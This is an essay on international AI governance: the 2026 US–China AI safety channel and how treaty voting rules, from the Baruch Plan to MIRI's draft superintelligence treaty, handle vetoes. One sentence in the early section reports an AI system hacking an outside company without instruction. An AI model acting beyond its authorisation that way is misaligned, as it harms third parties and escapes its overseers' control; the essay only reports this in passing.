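The AI incidents of 2026 did not start the US–China dialogue on AI safety. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start new talks, and Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, was already reporting former officials' views of those talks on 11 July, the day the Hugging Face attack began. Bessent had said in November 2025 that the two leaders might meet four times in 2026 to keep their trade truce alive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). With summits in May, September, November and December, almost any AI incident after the spring would have come less than five months before a Trump–Xi meeting, and it would have been tempting to credit the incident with whatever the leaders announced.

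Nor was it the first such dialogue. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

The trade truce gives both leaders a reason to make friendly announcements, whatever the subject. The September summit needed them because reporters found it short on breakthroughs. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* suggests that the promise of further meetings was perhaps the biggest result for both sides. An AI dialogue is attractive to announce because it sounds important and commits neither side to much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who thought the steps still mattered, because the resulting working groups could stop disputes from growing.

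But trade doesn't explain why the leaders chose a channel for incidents. If they had only wanted a harmless announcement, they could have set up a research exchange. Bessent pressed for the channel in September, two months after an AI system had hacked an outside company without anyone telling it to, and the hack probably had something to do with it. This is the best argument that the incidents changed the diplomacy, though it would be weaker if officials turned out to have already discussed such a channel in May.

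Domestic politics fits the November statements better than the September ones. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so every Trump nominee will need Democratic votes from January (Hanson 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). Voters in both parties had also shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. In that position, Trump might well prefer "moderate regulations" of his own to whatever the next Congress proposes.

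The outages are a rival explanation as well as a possible source of urgency. Bessent had already described the channel and the exchange of testing methods on 10 November, apparently before the worst outages, so the outages cannot explain either. They might explain Trump's language ten days later. He didn't admit to any alarm, and before the summit he told an interviewer that people should relax because these were "individual events", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*. But his cyber director lost his job on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that the outages did worry the administration.

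The lost election, the outages and the Shenzhen summit all fell within seventeen days, so careful reading cannot separate their effects on one man's choice of words. The evidence from the half-year also covers only one American president and one Chinese leader, who were getting on unusually well, and nearly everything known about their conversations comes from people with an interest in calling those conversations a success. A serious incident during a year with no summits planned would be much more informative. So would the first real alert on the channel, if one government used it to tell the other something it would rather have hidden.

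## Can an AI agreement be designed so that one state cannot stop it?

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control nuclear energy, with no country able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan failed. Later treaties included better ways to stop one state from blocking a decision, and several of these could work in an agreement on frontier AI. But none of them can make a state join, and an AI agreement depends on the United States and China more than most treaties depend on any two members.

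### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. He told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The new authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and would license or inspect the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

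*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a rival plan. It would have banned atomic weapons and required existing ones, which only the United States had, to be destroyed within three months. It would also have left each country to punish violators under its own laws and kept the veto.

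The Soviet Union had reason to fear being outvoted. In December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A similar majority could have decided whether the Soviet Union had cheated and how to punish it. The Commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto, so the abstentions effectively ended the plan. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the Commission's work.

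Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the veto clause was strategically irrelevant. They cite Henry Wallace, then US commerce secretary, who pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, despite a UN veto. This is mostly right, but a veto still matters because a war without UN approval is harder to justify and attracts fewer allies. A country that expected to be outvoted therefore had something to lose by giving up its veto.

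Still, the clause seems to have been the stated reason for the failure more than its cause. Even if both sides had agreed about the veto, they would have disagreed about who should disarm first. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan with little loss to itself. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, and by mid-1946 the US government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch also made compromise harder by telling the public that abolishing the veto was essential.

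This is one case, and historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. AI also differs from nuclear technology in that private companies develop most of it and outsiders find it harder to verify. But the dispute about stages would probably recur. Inspections thorough enough to reassure China about American laboratories might also reveal how those laboratories build their systems, and the country that admitted inspectors first would take the greater risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning. Zaidi and Dafoe also see some encouragement in it, because a frightening technology and a recent war led governments to take seriously a proposal that would normally have seemed naive.

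### How other treaties deal with objectors

States have to adopt a treaty, bring it into force, update it and respond to violations. A state can have a veto over one of these decisions but not the others.

| Agreement | Decision rule | Can one state block? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban treaty, 1997 | Two thirds could adopt the text; 40 ratifications brought it into force | No | More than 160 members at its peak, without the United States, Russia or China |
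| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Two thirds could adopt the text; 30 ratifications brought it into force | No | More than 110 members at its peak, without the same three |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, faster cuts | Two thirds, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others | No, but it can leave the treaty | Repeated faster cuts; every UN member has joined |
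| 1974 convention on safety at sea, technical rules | Amendments take effect unless more than a third of governments, or governments with half the world's shipping tonnage, object | No, but it can exempt itself | Regular updates |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), findings of violations | Simple majority of a 35-member board | Not on the board | The board can report a state, but the Security Council decides on sanctions |
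| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | All 44 named states must ratify | Yes, any of the 44 | Nine still missing in 2025 |

In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working by consensus, agreed only to restrict landmines, and the campaign to ban them then left the convention. That October Canada invited willing governments to return in December 1997 and sign a ban. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but it could not block the text and withdrew. The ban went ahead, and 122 countries signed it. Norway later led a similar process on cluster munitions, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route if the Geneva talks fail.

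The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do not bind the largest military powers. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending landmines in 2024. In 2025, five members of the mine ban that border Russia announced that they would leave, which suggests that it can be hard to keep renouncing a weapon that a threatening neighbour still has. However, open trade in anti-personnel mines largely stopped, so a treaty without the major powers can still affect what other countries buy and sell. That effect would be of limited help in preventing the development of a dangerous AI system in California or Hangzhou.

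Under the Montreal Protocol, members can vote to cut listed chemicals faster, and the decision binds even those that voted against it, so no single member can veto it. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve the use of CFCs, the best-known of the listed chemicals, by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to end most uses in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996. They reached both of these later decisions by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably helped, because a lone objector could not hold out for concessions.

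Shipping rules became easier to change after a 1974 safety convention began treating a government's silence as consent to an amendment. Under the 1960 convention, two thirds of the members had to accept each amendment explicitly, and several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973 never took effect, mostly because governments did not act on them. A similar consent rule covers pollution from ships, and in 2011 members used it to adopt energy-efficiency standards by 49 votes to 5. The standards took effect in 2013, although China and Saudi Arabia had voted against them.

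Events at the same body later showed how a powerful state can obstruct a majority without a veto. In April 2025, governments voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions, subject to a final vote that autumn. The United States then threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. In October, with the voting rule unchanged, governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

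A state that cannot veto a decision by the IAEA's board may be able to veto action once the board refers the case to another body. In 2011 the board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the UN Security Council, but Russia and China were opposed and the Council took no action. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around this problem. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because blocking that vote would bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the mechanism in August 2025, and the following month only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China still dispute that the sanctions legally returned.

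The test ban shows that drafters can also create vetoes. India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors ratify it, and India is one of them, so it still has a veto. The requirement made some sense, because a test ban without the countries able to build nuclear weapons would not have reassured anybody. The treaty has still had some influence, and only North Korea is known to have carried out nuclear test explosions between 1999 and 2025.

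### Why the same rules could create vetoes in AI

Many treaties take effect once countries with a set share of an industry have ratified them, instead of naming states that must ratify. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Such a threshold prevents an agreement from starting before it covers enough of the problem, and normally makes no single country indispensable.

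AI computing power is too concentrated for an agreement that no single state can stop, because about three quarters of it is in the United States. If a treaty needed members with two thirds, or even half, of the world's capacity to take effect, it could not start without the United States, even if every other country joined. Only a threshold of 25 percent or less would let the other countries start alone, and the treaty would then leave most computing power uncovered.

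If an AI treaty copied the shipping rule but used computing capacity instead of tonnage, it would also give the United States a veto, because a US objection alone would exceed the 50 percent limit. A double majority like the one used for ozone would require separate majorities among the leading AI states and the rest. If the leading group consisted of the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority of that group would require both.

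A treaty could prevent one state from blocking decisions on narrow technical questions by giving each member one vote on them. One such question is how much computing power a company may use before inspectors must approve the work. Larger changes could still need each state's consent, as in the ozone treaty. The United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on some limits, but they would know beforehand which ones.

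### What the AI drafts propose

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI systems far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 system. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country could stop such a run in any member state.

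Under the draft agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. The *Summary* explains that the draft is bilateral because the two countries lead in AI by a substantial margin. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto those changes. Only the council could amend the treaty. Other members could make recommendations, which the council could ignore.

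Under the draft, the technical body's director could tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, so either could block keeping the stricter limit. If the change instead stayed in force until both agreed to cancel it, as with the sanctions on Iran, either could block its removal. Both governments would probably hesitate to give an international official that much power.

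The council would also approve surprise inspections. Read literally, the consensus rule would let China and the United States each block inspections of their own laboratories, which is close to what Baruch wanted to prevent. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting countries gather their own intelligence and respond to violations without a prior vote. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes, as a last resort. The council would review them afterwards.

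This treaty article applies Wallace's argument. Nobody can veto the punishment because nobody has to authorise it. But a state could start a war by misreading the evidence or using the treaty as a pretext. The draft requires actions to be necessary and proportionate, but if the United States wrongly attacked a data centre, the council could not condemn the attack without American consent.

*Article III* takes nearly the opposite approach. This undated draft, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI authors, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes. A simple majority could approve an inspection, and two thirds could appoint or dismiss the director. With all 15 members present, eight votes would be enough to inspect an American or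 Chinese laboratory even if both countries objected. The United States and China would therefore be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946, except that the draft would also require them to stop their most advanced work.

Judit Bayer, a legal scholar, proposes dividing decisions by subject. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) suggests that the EU start an organisation of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups solely to prevent catastrophe. The organisation would not address human rights or other values on which governments disagree. A longer version, *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, would give states a veto over basic standards but not over technical enforcement. It is unclear whether each government would have this veto or only governments as a group.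 If each had one, a single state could stop the organisation from adopting any standards to enforce.

The organisation's main power would come from a registry of the interfaces through which other software connects to advanced AI systems. It could cut off a company that broke the rules by removing it from the registry, without a vote among governments. Bayer acknowledges that developers could get around this by using unregistered interfaces or running systems privately. The proposal also leaves open what would happen if the United States or China refused to take part. If the main American companies stayed out of the registry, the organisation would have little access to withhold from them.

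*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a binding agreement that would not need the superpowers to cooperate at first. It argues that countries unable to compete in AI should form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Otherwise, they may have to make what the post calls a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty after winning the race.

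| Proposal | Who would propose rules | Who could block them | If the United States or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty | The technical body; the two governments for amendments | Either of the two | The central bargain fails |
| Superintelligence agency | The agency's staff and council | No single state | The agency cannot inspect that country's developers without its permission |
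| EU-led registry | Expert working groups | States, on basic standards only | Left open |
| Middle-power coalition | The founding governments | Neither superpower, at the start | The coalition goes ahead and tries to deter both |

No government with a leading AI industry has agreed to any of these proposals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and a voting rule cannot create it.

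### Getting reluctant states to join

Removing a veto makes an agreement easier to adopt but can make joining less attractive. A leading AI state that stays out keeps a de facto veto whatever the voting rules. Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the advocacy group Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, argues that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 countries would not matter without the United States and China. His claim is too strong for agreements on access or testing standards, but about right for a worldwide halt.

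Vetoes can also discourage states from joining. An American president who agreed to stop the most advanced training would want to know that China had stopped too. If China could veto every inspection on its territory, the president would have much less assurance of that, and China would have the same concern about an American veto. A powerful state wants a veto over decisions that restrict it but does not want its rival to have one. The drafters therefore have to determine which loss of control each government would accept in return for more certainty about the other.

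One option is to make staying out worse for the state that might block the agreement. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. An AI agreement could similarly deny non-members goods or markets. The earlier state wants rules at 20 and faces a no-deal outcome of 10. If exclusion took away goods or markets worth 20 points to it, staying out would be as bad for it as rules 30 points from its favourite, and it would accept anything up to 50 instead of 30.

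Scher and colleagues rely heavily on such measures. Under their proposal, only members could own or operate large clusters of AI chips, and the coalition would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to everyone else, possibly followed by sanctions. This might well bring in most other countries if the United States and China, which control much of what the others need, had already agreed. It would work far less well as a way for other countries to pressure those two. A middle-power coalition could restrict access to its markets and, if the Netherlands and Taiwan joined despite their ties to Washington, to important parts of the chip supply chain. But the dispute over shipping emissions shows how the United States may respond to a majority it dislikes.

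Benefits can work alongside penalties. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for alternatives to ozone-damaging chemicals, which made it easier for large countries such as China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement could offer members computing power, safe AI systems or help with cyber defence. These would appeal most to countries that lack them, so the United States would need something else, such as reliable information about Chinese projects that it could not obtain alone.

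Linking safety rules to American export controls would give China a reason to accept inspections that it would otherwise reject, since it could gain access to chips in return. But every linked issue brings in more people who can say no. Members of Congress who might tolerate an AI safety agreement could still oppose selling advanced chips to China.

A smaller group could also begin with less demanding commitments. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if the United States and China both halted, developers elsewhere might take a couple of years. Starting with two countries would thus allow some time to recruit others, provided that no stage left either side badly exposed if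 the other walked away, a condition Baruch's plan did not meet.

Starting with a few states also determines who writes the rules. If the United States and China begin alone, other governments will receive a finished text, face sanctions if they refuse it, and have no vote on amendments if they accept it. If middle powers begin, they can write the text themselves but may have to reopen it when a superpower wants to join. They could reduce this risk by fixing the core obligations and leaving numerical limits open to later votes, although a government with most of the world's computing power would probably ask to renegotiate both.
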